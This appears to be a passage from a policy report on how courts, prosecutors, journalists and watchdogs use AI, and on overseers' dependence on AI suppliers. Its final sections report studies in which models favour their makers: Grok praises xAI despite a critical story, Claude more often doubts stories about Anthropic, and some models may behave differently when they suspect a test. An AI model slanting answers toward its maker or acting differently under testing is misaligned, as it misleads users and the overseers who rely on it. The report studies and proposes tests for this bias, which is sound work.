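The foundation ended up with millions of documents to search. Its expert witness Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science who has studied the oil industry's climate messaging, used OpenAI's models on a private Microsoft server to narrow them to a set she could read. Twigger writes in *When Expert AI Prompts Become Evidence* that Oreskes testified to reading every document the AI selected and said that AI wrote none of her report. Few advocacy groups could have afforded to have lawyers read millions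 of documents, so her use of AI is close to what supporters of AI for watchdogs have in mind. The public accounts of the case don't give the number of relevant documents the search missed.

Shell then demanded the prompts. On 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to produce them, reasoning that the way an expert narrows down the evidence is part of her method. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) calls this apparently the first such order from a federal court. The foundation says it has no prompts to hand over, only search terms it has already disclosed. In June the district judge suspended the order while he considered the foundation's objection.

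The two disputes are uncomfortable for outsiders, because LinkedIn could keep its error rates private while the environmental group faced an order to reveal how it had searched. The legal reasons differ, since expert witnesses have to explain their methods in a way that parties answering document requests do not. Shell also has a legitimate interest in checking whether the search favoured documents that hurt it. Even so, a watchdog that plans to use AI in court should keep every prompt from the first day.

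Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, has used AI review for longer. It tried it in its Rolls-Royce investigation, then made it available in all its cases. The Lawyer's *SFO to use AI on all cases after landmark Rolls-Royce investigation* reports that the system could process half a million documents a day. The office's technology chief said at the time that its data had quadrupled in a year, according to Legal Futures' *Bad news for barristers*.

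English prosecutors must disclose material that might help the defence, so a search that misses documents can wreck a prosecution. In a case that the same office brought involving the security company G4S, the defendants went free without a trial after their lawyers discovered a fault in the office's older search software. The software had missed words followed by certain punctuation marks, which hid large numbers of relevant documents, as the Law Gazette describes.

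In February 2026 the office dropped a ten-year-old bribery case against former executives of London Mining after more trouble with its old software, and began reviewing 20 other cases, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure* (2026). A separate review of 66 past convictions found nothing that cast doubt on them. The faults were in ordinary keyword software, not AI. Checking a random sample of the documents the search had excluded would probably have exposed the punctuation problem years earlier.

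### Rules that would help

Courts already have several ways to make parties search their records properly. The parties often negotiate a search protocol at the start of a case, and a judge can make it a court order. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign each response to a document request to certify that she made a reasonable inquiry. If the other side proves that the search was inadequate, the judge can order a new one.

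The weak point is proving how accurate the search was. In the LinkedIn case, the protocol required the parties to disclose that they were using technology-assisted review, and Beeler would not read any further duty into it. An overseer should therefore ask for the protocol to require error measurements before the search begins, while the organisation still wants something in return, such as having fewer employees' files searched.

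The most useful duty would be to draw a random sample of the whole collection before anybody applies keywords or AI. An outsider, such as a court-appointed neutral expert, would read the sample and count how many of its relevant documents the organisation eventually produced. If 1% of the collection is relevant, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 relevant documents. Reading it would take 200 hours and would estimate recall, the share of relevant documents produced, to within about eight percentage points. If 7% is relevant, as in the opioid documents, a sample of about 1,400 would give the same precision.

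Comparing a sample of the original pile with the final production would catch errors from bad keywords, a bad classifier and careless reviewers. It would miss the files of employees whom nobody chose to search, and messages that officials deleted or sent from private phones.

Judges don't seem eager to dictate review methods. Burges Salmon's *The use of AI in disclosure* reports that in December 2025, in a class action over Facebook users' data, the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal neither required nor forbade AI review. The tribunal doubted that language models would cope with a case of that complexity.

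A legislature is freer to choose what it asks for but has less power to enforce its requests. A committee could require sampling in its subpoena, but if it asked a judge to enforce that requirement, the judge would want to know whether it was reasonable.

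## What has AI added to investigative journalism and civil-society watchdogs?

Reporters and watchdog groups rely on leaks, interviews, published records and freedom-of-information requests because they can't subpoena anyone. So far AI has helped them most with searching document collections too large for their staff to read in full. It has done less to get documents released or to make officials act on what the documents show.

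Since 2024, the Pulitzer Prizes, the leading awards in American journalism, have required entrants to disclose their use of AI. In 2026, five winners and three finalists disclosed using it, a record, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. They used it mainly to search large sets of documents. Prize-winning newsrooms are not typical, but more is known about their methods.

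### The Epstein files

In November 2025 Congress ordered the Justice Department to release its records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender with connections in politics, business and royalty. The department released more than 3.5 million documents, 180,000 images and 2,000 videos. One person reading 50 documents an hour would need 70,000 hours, or about 35 working years, to finish the documents.

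Five newsrooms told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that the department's search page was so awkward that they built or adopted better tools. The BBC copied the files into its own database, where reporters searched for unusual words because common ones returned too many results. The Guardian used Giant, its in-house search system. The Miami Herald, whose reporting had revived the Epstein case in 2018, used Google's Pinpoint and the legal review software Everlaw.

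The New York Times built the most tools, which it describes in its Online News Association awards entry, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*. One searched by meaning instead of exact words, including in images and videos. Another, an AI agent, answered reporters' questions about the whole collection, with citations, and compared what it found with what the Times had already published. Reporters treated the answers as tips and checked them against the original files.

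The tools still depended on people who knew the subject. Before the release, the Times team listed about 30 names and the questions it wanted to answer about them. Kirsten Danis, who edits its investigations, told the Reuters Institute that the hardest part was finding things nobody knew to look for. George Zornick of the Guardian worried that AI could misread an email and overstate somebody's connection to Epstein, which could ruin an innocent person and bring a lawsuit. None of the editors interviewed named a story that only AI could have found.

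A BBC listener found one of the biggest stories by searching for initials, shortened names and places. She found an email in which Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, appeared to share confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. Police arrested Mountbatten-Windsor on 19 February 2026 on suspicion of misconduct in public office. He has denied wrongdoing in his dealings with Epstein.

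Volunteers also made the files easier to search. 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes how a Reddit user had already used AI to index more than 8,100 files from an earlier release by a House committee. The site Jmail, which displays Epstein's emails like an ordinary inbox, reported 25 million visitors. Bellingcat, an outlet that investigates using public material, hosts an online community of about 40,000 people, and members set up their own channel on the files. Its rules forbid speculation and require a link to the source of every claim. The listener's discovery suggests that a free public search tool may do as much for accountability as a sophisticated one inside a single newsroom.

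### Other investigations

The Associated Press used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents about surveillance technology in China, and its reporters spoke to more than 100 sources. Kang (2025) reported that American technology companies had largely designed and built China's surveillance state. Companies had previously said they didn't know how customers used their products, a claim reporters can check against internal documents. The AP series won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting.

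In a search like this, a false alarm does little harm, because a reporter reads the document before quoting it. Missed documents are the bigger risk, as in the Redgrave test.

Errors matter differently when the finding is a number. To measure how many sexualised deepfakes Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted on the social network X, the Times collected 525,000 images. It used one computer vision model to detect women and another to detect sexualised content, and concluded that at least 41% of the posts likely contained sexualised images of women.

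Journalists can't check half a million images by hand, but they can check a random sample. Suppose software flags 41% of images, and a sample shows that 90% of the flagged images were flagged correctly and 5% of the unflagged ones should have been flagged. The true share would be about 40%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the software had missed none, it would be 37%. A newsroom that publishes such a count should also publish the result of its sample.

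The Times had AI rate more than six million words of Donald Trump's speeches for rambling, fixation and profanity, then used the ratings to find examples for an article on how his speech had changed over a decade. Profanity is easy to check in a transcript, but rambling is a matter of opinion, and a model's rating of it may depend on its instructions or on how the transcript was punctuated. Journalists vetted the examples, but showing that the trend was real would also take human ratings of a random sample, and probably ratings of other politicians as they aged.

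The Times also used AI to search hundreds of thousands of mailing-list posts for clues to the identity of Bitcoin's inventor, who wrote under a pseudonym. The writing habits it found pointed to one person. Journalists can confirm that the posts show these habits and still be unsure whether the habits identify the inventor.

A more cautious approach is to let people decide and have the model look for mistakes. Times staff classified the Securities and Exchange Commission's cryptocurrency cases by hand, then used GPT-5 to check their work. This saves no time, but it can catch mistakes that tired reporters make.

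Some of this work does not need a frontier model. CNTI's *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026) describes how the Swiss broadcaster SRF trained a conventional classifier on real and fake Instagram profiles and used it to show that influencers often buy fake followers and likes. In 2023 the Times trained software to find bomb craters in satellite images of southern Gaza, and journalists reviewed the results by hand.

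The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, which coordinated the Panama Papers investigation into offshore companies in 2016, gives less detail about what AI has done for it. ICIJ's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) credits machine learning with making its newest tools deeper and more efficient. According to the report, *China Targets*, ICIJ's investigation of how Beijing pursues critics abroad, drew on leaked documents, which software may have helped with, and United Nations procurement data. It also drew on interviews with people targeted in 23 countries, which software couldn't have supplied.

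### How often the tools are wrong

Newsrooms seldom publish their AI tools' error rates, so most public evidence on accuracy comes from tests of ordinary chatbots. In February 2025 the BBC reported that its journalists had asked four chatbots 100 questions about the news and found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the quotations the chatbots attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article. A larger test by European public broadcasters later that year found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers.

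These figures are more than a year old, which is a long time for AI models, and the chatbots were searching the open web. A 2026 model working from a fixed folder of documents should do better, though it's unclear by how much. Invented quotations, like invented court cases, are easy to catch with an ordinary search, but a person still has to read the whole email to catch a real quotation that means something different in context.

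Language models have also become useful for working out where a photograph was taken. When Bellingcat tested this in 2025, the best models beat Google Lens, an image search tool. An investigator still has to match the suggested place against landmarks or street images, because a model will give a confident answer even when it is wrong.

Checking takes up much of the time that faster searching saves. Suppose an agent produces 200 leads about a politician, each lead takes two hours to check, and ten turn out to be publishable. The newsroom spends 400 hours checking, or 40 for every publishable lead. Some leads take far longer, since a reporter may need flight logs or a second witness to confirm that a meeting mentioned in an email took place.

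AI also makes forgeries easier to produce. Danis said AI-generated fakes of the Epstein files were circulating online alongside real lines taken out of context. Guardian reporters used screenshots on social media as starting points and looked for the original in the official release. They could do this because the Justice Department had published the files. With a private leak there may be no original to check against, and an AI system summarising the leak will include any planted forgery.

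### Keeping sources secret

A newsroom that uploads a leak to an outside AI service gives the provider a copy. Micah Lee, a journalist and security specialist, recommends Pinpoint for public material such as the Epstein files. But he warns in *How to easily dig through the Epstein files yourself* that using it means sharing the data with Google, so for private data he suggests Aleph, a document search tool that investigative journalists developed.

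Removing a source's name from a leaked document may not protect the source. If only four officials received a memo, investigators can narrow their search to those four. A government can also demand records from the company that holds them, and the newsroom may not find out in time to object. The US Justice Department sought the email logs of four New York Times reporters from Google, which ran the paper's email. In 2021 it obtained a court order that barred the few Times lawyers and executives who knew from telling their own newsroom.

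A contract that forbids the AI company from keeping data reduces this risk, because the company has nothing to hand over later. For the most dangerous leaks, a newsroom can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, on computers it controls. The model will probably be weaker than the best commercial ones, and somebody has to maintain and secure the machines. Accepting these drawbacks is reasonable when a source could go to prison, but makes little sense for documents that a government has already published.

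### Who can afford it

The model's fee is often not the main expense. If the three million pages that the Times searched hold 400 words each, they contain about 1.6 billion tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. At $1 to $5 per million tokens, a model could read everything once for $1,600 to $8,000. Reading images or asking repeated questions would cost more, but an engineer's salary would still be several times larger.

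Large newsrooms have an advantage in engineers and reporters. Hundreds of Times journalists now use Cheatsheet, an in-house tool that looks like a spreadsheet and runs vetted AI steps, such as extracting quotations or translating, on thousands of rows at once. The Wall Street Journal used an internal language model to summarise thousands of public documents on the Texas floods. The Minnesota Star Tribune, a regional paper, used ChatGPT to translate a school shooter's diary written in imitation Cyrillic, then had language experts check the translation, which was the more important step. The Miami Herald had to choose its subjects carefully when covering the Epstein files because larger outlets had more reporters working on them.

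Journalists in poorer countries seem to have access to chatbots but little support. In late 2024, the Thomson Reuters Foundation surveyed more than 200 journalists in over 70 countries, mostly in the Global South. About 82% used AI in their work, but only 13% said their newsroom had an official AI policy. The respondents weren't a random sample, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. A reporter whose newsroom lacks an AI policy or a secure licence is more likely to paste a source's document into a personal account.

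A small newsroom can already search published records well with free tools. It will struggle with a large confidential leak, which requires secure machines and weeks of checking. It would do better to share that work with a larger partner. Partnerships like this produced the Panama Papers.

### Watching public contracts

Watchdogs that monitor government spending have an easier starting point, because many governments publish their contracts as data. Ukraine publishes its tenders on Prozorro, and the anti-corruption group Transparency International Ukraine checks them for problems through its DOZORRO project. Transparency International Ukraine (2018) announced that AI would rank tenders by risk and that activists would make the final decisions. Prozorro's own analytics now use machine learning to flag risky tenders for auditors and citizens, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *AI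 in public procurement* (2026).

According to Transparency International Ukraine, DOZORRO's team has processed about 41,000 risky tenders since November 2017, sent about 37,000 appeals to buyers and regulators, and "fixed" more than 5,800 tenders worth over $273 million. Fixing roughly one tender in seven is a good record for a group with no enforcement powers, but most of the flagged tenders did not change.

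DOZORRO claimed to have prevented 239.7 million hryvnias (roughly $5.7 million) of inefficient spending in December 2025, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *UAH 239.7 Million in Savings*. In one case, DOZORRO's analysts found that a building contractor was charging a National Guard institute 4,159 hryvnias for a cubic metre of concrete that other suppliers sold for 3,357 to 3,573. They told the institute in April that it was likely overpaying by 2.6 million hryvnias, and in July the institute replied that it had already analysed the prices. The institute and the contractor eventually cut the contract by 8.1 million.

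DOZORRO lists the whole 8.1 million among its results, although that is three times the overpayment it had found. The monthly total also includes 12.9 million hryvnias that officials had already paid and prosecutors are now investigating, which is a saving only if somebody recovers it. The rest is more convincing, since 152.3 million came from reductions in contract prices and 66.5 million from tenders that buyers cancelled and didn't repeat.

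People did the comparisons and wrote the letters, and the totals don't separate tenders that software picked from those that activists noticed themselves. In December the team analysed 84 tenders and found violations in 46 (55%). As with the alerts from Brazil's Alice system, a fair test would also check randomly chosen tenders. If half of those also had violations, the ranking would add very little.

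*Rosie the Robot* (Cuducos and Córdova, 2019) reports that members of Brazil's Congress submit more than 20,000 expense claims a month. Volunteers founded Operação Serenata de Amor to check them, and built Rosie, a program that flags suspicious claims. Rosie had flagged over 8,000 since 2016, according to Rights CoLab's *Operação Serenata de Amor*. That is less than half of one month's claims, and some of them may be legitimate.

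Rosie's creators found that complaining through official channels was inefficient, so they had the program post its findings on Twitter. Eduardo Gonçalves, one of the founders, writes in the World Bank's *Rosie the Robot* that this made members of Congress explain themselves and change their behaviour. Public pressure can work faster than a court case, but it depends on people paying attention and on the platform continuing to host the program.

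Official bodies have more power than watchdogs to act on an alert. South Korea's competition regulator uses AI to look for signs of bid rigging, and over seven years it has imposed fines worth nearly 40 times the system's maintenance costs, according to the Open Contracting Partnership. The Alice software screened nearly 191,000 Brazilian purchases in 2023 and prompted audits of contracts worth over $4.5 billion. A watchdog with the same software would have to persuade an auditor, a prosecutor or the public to act.

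Groups without machine learning can start with fixed rules. The Hungarian organisation K-Monitor runs a tool that flags a tender when, for example, it attracts few bidders or the buyer gives no advance notice. Such rules are easy to explain to a journalist or an official who disputes an alert. But companies that know the rules can avoid triggering them, which is a reason to add less predictable methods once the simple ones work.

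### When agencies receive too many requests

Many of the records watchdogs want are not public. AI can draft a freedom-of-information request, cite the relevant law and adapt the request for fifty agencies in a few minutes. British government bodies received a record 94,526 requests in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the system, says AI is increasing the number and complexity of requests, and that some misquote the law.

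US federal agencies received about 1.5 million Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests in 2024, nearly double the number five years earlier, with no more staff to handle them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Too Many FOIA Requests, Too Little Transparency* (2026) attributes part of the increase to automated systems paid for with right-wing money. Twenty-five large departments and agencies then lost 16% of their full-time FOIA officers between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and their backlogs grew by 27%, according to OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

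AI's share of the rise in records requests is uncertain. Besides AI, Massoglia (2026), in *People are requesting more government records than ever*, points to greater public interest in holding government to account and to requests from companies and advocacy groups. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 surges in demand on public services in 11 countries that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI. Officials made the link in 58 of them. They say their method can't prove that AI caused any surge. In almost every case, people had used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves, so agents that file requests on their own could increase demand further.

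A modest excess of requests soon causes long delays. If an office can answer 1,000 requests a month and receives 1,300, its backlog grows by 300 a month. After a year, 3,600 requests are waiting, and a reporter who files a new one will wait more than three and a half months before anyone looks at it, whether or not the extra requests are sincere.

Governments can quickly reduce the number of requests by charging fees, and Australia's government has considered reintroducing them because of AI-generated requests. Schmitz and colleagues point out that such measures also make it harder for ordinary people to use the service. A $30 fee would matter little to a company but could stop a local campaigner who needs records from twenty councils. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services, which could deter bulk requests but might also deter people who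 fear retaliation.

The British regulator, the ICO, has kept the existing law and told officials to treat requests alike however people write them. But in its advice on requests that officials may refuse as vexatious, the ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* mentions groups that use AI to send many related requests as part of a campaign, which could easily describe a serious watchdog. Agencies can also use AI to answer requests faster. MuckRock's *Three predictions about AI's impact on FOIA and how you can help* gives the example of the US State Department, which has used it to speed up declassification reviews, though officials still decide what to withhold.

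### A public tracker of government AI

This backlog is a practical problem for the monitoring programme that Forethought proposes for government AI. The programme would first identify which uses matter most for preventing a concentration of power. An automated tracker would then watch for relevant executive orders, agency directives, memos, emergency declarations, purchases and reclassification decisions. Staff would send systematic freedom-of-information requests for procurement records, decisions about how agencies use AI, and usage logs, and publish reports on the most important developments.

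AI is well suited to tracking changes in government contracts, because no watchdog has enough staff to read every procurement notice. For example, an immigration agency might expand a contract for translation software to also cover analysis of social media posts, and the change might appear in one line of a notice. A model that reads every notice could flag it, and a researcher could then request the contract and find out what the agency had bought.

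The requests are a weaker part of the plan, at least if the programme sends many of them. Law Street Media's *FOIAengine* counted over 100 requests to federal agencies about their use of AI, several of them about Elsa, the Food and Drug Administration's chatbot for staff. More requests on the same subjects would join the same queues. The programme could do more by collecting the answers others have already received, publishing them in one place, and sending a few precise requests for whatever is missing. It would also need money for lawyers, because an agency that ignores a request may not answer until somebody sues.

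The tracker, like the government's own inventory, would be weakest on military and intelligence uses, because freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold classified documents. It could at least record when agencies stop publishing information they used to report, such as the details of a contract.

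## What happens when overseers depend on the AI companies they scrutinise?

A watchdog that tracks the government's AI contracts will probably use a model from a company that holds some of them. This is vendor dependence, an overseer's reliance on an AI supplier that could withdraw, limit or bias the service. The problem is worst when the overseer is scrutinising its own supplier. Legislative committees investigate AI companies, courts hear lawsuits against them and newspapers report on them, often using those companies' tools.

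| How dependence could affect oversight | Observed or feared? |
|---|---|
| The supplier withdraws the service | Observed with email at an international court, though who cut it off is disputed |
| The price rises after a cheap first year | Feared; the cheap offers are real |
| The supplier's terms forbid a use | Observed with military customers and AI researchers |
| The supplier sees confidential queries | Suppliers often hold them; misuse against an overseer is only feared |
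| The model refuses a request | Observed, mostly in mild forms |
| The model's answers favour its maker | Observed in tests of some companies' models |
| The overseer censors itself | Feared, and hard to measure |

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions over the court's investigations of Americans and of citizens of allies such as Israel, and the government sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, at the same time. According to *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

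Microsoft (2025) disputed the implication, saying it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never suspended its services to the court. So Khan was disconnected, and the disagreement is over who made that decision. Microsoft maintains that the court controls its users' access. The company later apologised to a UK parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the episode, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

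According to The Stack, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported on 30 October 2025 that the court would move to openDesk, an open-source office suite that a German government centre maintains. Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025) reports that the move covered about 1,800 workstations. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports that the court had stopped using Microsoft's software by 25 September 2026.

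Using a European supplier did not guarantee continued service either. That same month ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court. *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), from the Russian trade publication CNews, attributes such departures to fear of US sanctions.

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. According to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*, American companies may keep supplying email, cloud storage, cybersecurity and business software under a licence with no end date. A broader licence covering rent, salaries and most other dealings expires on 7 April 2027. Peter Harrell of Georgetown University, quoted in Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, thinks Washington exempted technology to avoid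 driving Europeans away from American suppliers.

The exemption doesn't cover judges and prosecutors whom the US has sanctioned individually, and they lead the court's investigations and trials. Companies outside the US also risk sanctions if they give those people technological support. The licence's examples of business software include payroll and procurement, so lawyers would have to decide whether the licence also covers a model that searches war crimes evidence. Thorne (2025), in *Artificial Sanctions*, raised the question of the court's AI and digital evidence tools within weeks of the first order.

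This is the best-documented case of an overseer losing a service, but it involved email, and the pressure came from a government. Such sanctions threaten foreign institutions and civil-society groups, but not the US Congress or American courts. In September 2025, the US sanctioned Palestinian organisations under the same order.

Suppliers can also choose to withdraw services. In 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian published allegations about a military unit. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that, like every company, "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers." Many people who want stronger oversight would welcome the withdrawal, but Microsoft has the same discretion over customers that investigate it.

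### Why the Senate left out Claude

In March 2026 the Senate approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for use with official data, but not Anthropic's Claude. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*, mentions that Anthropic was in dispute with the Trump administration but doesn't say this was the reason. The sergeant at arms did not answer FedScoop's questions about the approval process.

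Anthropic would not let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a month later a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

The Senate's internal notice approving the three chatbots came less than two weeks after Trump's order, which raises the suspicion that the order influenced the choice, although it did not bind the Senate. The Senate may instead have simply upgraded the tools it already knew. The three chatbots it allowed for limited use in 2023 also came from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so Claude was missing long before the dispute. The House had conditionally approved Claude Pro, which shows that Claude could pass a congressional review. Outsiders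 could probably tell whether the order influenced the Senate if it published the dates on which each company applied and each review ended.

The dispute affected Congress and the courts more directly through purchasing. In August 2025 Anthropic had agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1, under a deal with the General Services Administration (GSA), the executive agency that negotiates government purchases. When GSA ended the agreement in February, it announced that Congress and the courts had also lost access through its contracts. They could still try to buy from Anthropic directly, but an overseer that buys AI through the executive can lose its supplier over a dispute it isn't part of.

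### Cheap offers and concentrated buying

In 2025 several AI developers, including Anthropic, offered federal agencies a year of access for $1 or less through GSA's OneGov programme. FedScoop could not establish whether the Senate received similar terms from the companies it approved.

The price is likely to rise, because a company can't supply a costly service for $1 indefinitely. Microsoft's standard business price for Copilot has been $30 per user per month. At that price, an office of 50 people would pay $18,000 a year, which a federal court could afford but a local newsroom might not. By the time the price rises, staff may have built their saved prompts, training and file connections around one product, so switching would cost more than the difference in licence fees. Software companies often raise prices once customers depend on their products, but that they will do so with AI for overseers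 is a prediction, and nobody has documented it happening.

Congress already relies heavily on one product, Copilot. The House's 6,000 licences would cost about $2.2 million a year at the standard price, while the other House AI spending that POPVOX counted comes to about $125,000 a year. Copilot would cost more than that even at a 90% discount.

Counting products also overstates the variety of models, because Copilot has run mostly on OpenAI's models. A Senate aide who checks Copilot's answer against ChatGPT's may be consulting two versions of the same model.

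### Confidential queries, subpoenas and self-censorship

An investigator's questions reveal what she suspects. If a committee aide asks ChatGPT which of OpenAI's statements to Congress conflict with its court filings, OpenAI could learn the subject of a hearing weeks in advance. Nobody has shown that an AI company has used an overseer's queries to learn about an investigation, and a contract can forbid it.

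Promises to delete data can also fail for reasons outside the supplier's control. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in May 2025 the judge handling evidence in the case ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. The order did not cover enterprise customers or those whose contracts provided for no data retention, so a reporter with a personal account had less protection than a newsroom with a negotiated contract. OpenAI said its duty to keep new chats ended that September.

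In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit groups that had criticised it, including Encode and The Midas Project, as part of its court battle with Elon Musk. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy brought the papers to his home, and that they demanded private messages about a California AI bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. A company in litigation may legitimately ask that, but responding to a subpoena is expensive for a group with a handful of staff. A group can be subpoenaed even if it uses none of OpenAI's products, so switching to another supplier would not protect it.

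An AI company's terms of use can discourage scrutiny even if the company never sues anyone. In 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith safety testing from account suspensions and legal action. They argued that the companies' terms, written to stop abuse, also deterred independent testers.

Many publishers now earn money from AI companies, which would seem to put them under similar pressure, but some are also suing AI companies. The New York Times licensed its work to Amazon in 2025 while suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and its reporters have used OpenAI's GPT-5 for their work. News Corp licensed its newspapers' content to OpenAI in 2024, and later that year its subsidiaries Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity, an AI search company.

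These lawsuits show that dependence doesn't silence publishers altogether. But in both cases the publisher sued companies that were not paying it and made peace with one that was, which is what one would expect if money bought some goodwill. To find out whether such deals affect journalism, a researcher could compare how often a paper ran critical stories about an AI company before and after a deal, using papers without deals as a control.

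### Do models favour their makers?

Finke and Casper (2026) ran the most thorough test of this in *Corporate Loyalty*. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and used 25 prompts to ask 21 models, three from each company, about the stories. Some prompts asked for a summary and others for advice, such as whether to boycott the company. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourably it treated the company.

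Some stories are worse than others, and some models are kinder to everyone, so a simple comparison of averages would mislead. Finke and Casper fitted this equation to the scores:

score = *μ* + *model* + *story* + *judge* + *prompt* + *θχ* + error

Here *μ* is the overall average, and the next four terms adjust for each model, story, judge and prompt. The value of *χ* is +½ when a model discusses its own maker and −½ otherwise, so *θ* measures the extra favour a maker receives. If *θ* were 1, a model would be as favourable as possible to its maker and as harsh as possible to everyone else. The last column below gives *θ* in points on the 1-to-5 scale.

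| Company | *θ* (95% interval) | Extra favour, in points |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 (0.135 to 0.161) | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 (0.065 to 0.099) | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 (0.031 to 0.064) | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 (0.023 to 0.048) | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 (−0.015 to 0.022) | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 (−0.017 to 0.012) | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 (−0.025 to 0.002) | −0.04 |

The first four results are too large to be due to chance. In one example, a user showed xAI's Grok 4.3 a blog post reporting that Grok had looked up Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. When the user asked how he should change his dealings with xAI, the model recommended no change and praised the company's transparency.

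One way Claude may favour Anthropic is by doubting stories about it more readily. Anthropic's models expressed doubt that a story was genuine in about 22% of answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of answers about other companies. Claude might likewise express too much doubt about a leaked Anthropic memo that an investigator gives it. However, two of the Claude models sometimes disclosed that Anthropic had made them and told the user to weigh their answers accordingly, which no other model did. In one case, Claude declined to say whether to boycott Anthropic because of the conflict of interest.

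Finke and Casper checked for two sources of error and found that the judging models did not favour their own makers, and that adjusting for news that broke after a model's training barely changed the results. They had few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, though, and several models may have behaved differently if they recognised a test. Claude sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. The researchers also noted that, at the four companies whose models favoured their maker, the newest of the three models was the least partial. For OpenAI the difference was tiny, with *θ* at 0.031 for GPT-5.5 and 0.032 for the much older GPT-4o.

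The experiment doesn't show why this happens. A company might deliberately train its model to protect the company's reputation, or do so by accident, for example by training on employees' writing. A model might also develop the tendency by itself. Overseers need to correct for the tilt in all three cases, although deliberate training would be a scandal worth investigating.

Bias also varies with the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models a social media post claiming that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. It asked how likely the claim was to be true and varied which AI company the post tagged. Claude Opus 4.7 rated the claim slightly more likely when the post tagged Anthropic. GPT-5.5, which had favoured OpenAI in Finke and Casper's test, showed no such preference, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.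 An earlier benchmark, *DarkBench* (2025), asks models directly which AI is the most advanced. A company could easily train a model that answers this question modestly but still softens a summary of the company's misconduct.

### A test an institution could run

Suppose an audit office wants to know whether it can use company A's model to investigate company A. It could proceed as follows:

1. Staff choose 20 files about company A from closed matters and list ten damaging facts in each before any model reads them.
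2. They make a second copy of each file in which a fictional company replaces company A.
3. They give both copies, with identical instructions, to company A's model, a rival's model and an open-weight model that runs on the office's own computers.
4. Staff who don't know which model wrote which answer count the listed facts it reports, any accusations it invents, and whether it concludes that the company did wrong.

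The results might look like this, out of 200 facts:

| Model | Facts reported, real name | Facts reported, fictional name |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's | 150 | 170 |
| Rival's | 160 | 162 |
| Open-weight | 140 | 141 |

When the files use company A's real name, its model misses more facts than the rival's model but fewer than the open-weight one. When they use a fictional name, company A's model misses the fewest of the three, which shows that it leaves out 20 facts when they concern its maker. The open-weight model misses the most, but the name makes little difference to its results. The audit office could use the rival's model, or disguise the names in the files it gives company A's model and have people restore them afterwards.

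A model may recognise a famous scandal from its details even when the files are disguised. The rival also has an interest in company A looking bad, so staff should count invented accusations as well as omissions. Scoring the test's 120 answers at 20 minutes each would take 40 hours, and preparing the files would probably take longer.

A test of this size would catch a large bias but could miss a small one. If answers scored from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of about one point, a tester would need about 45 answers about the maker and 45 about other companies to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as xAI's. Detecting a gap as small as OpenAI's with the same probability would take roughly 750 of each. A single newsroom can't do that for every new model, but a shared body could do it once and publish the result. The test environment that Ho and Martin propose for judges would be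 a natural place for it.

### Remedies and what they cost

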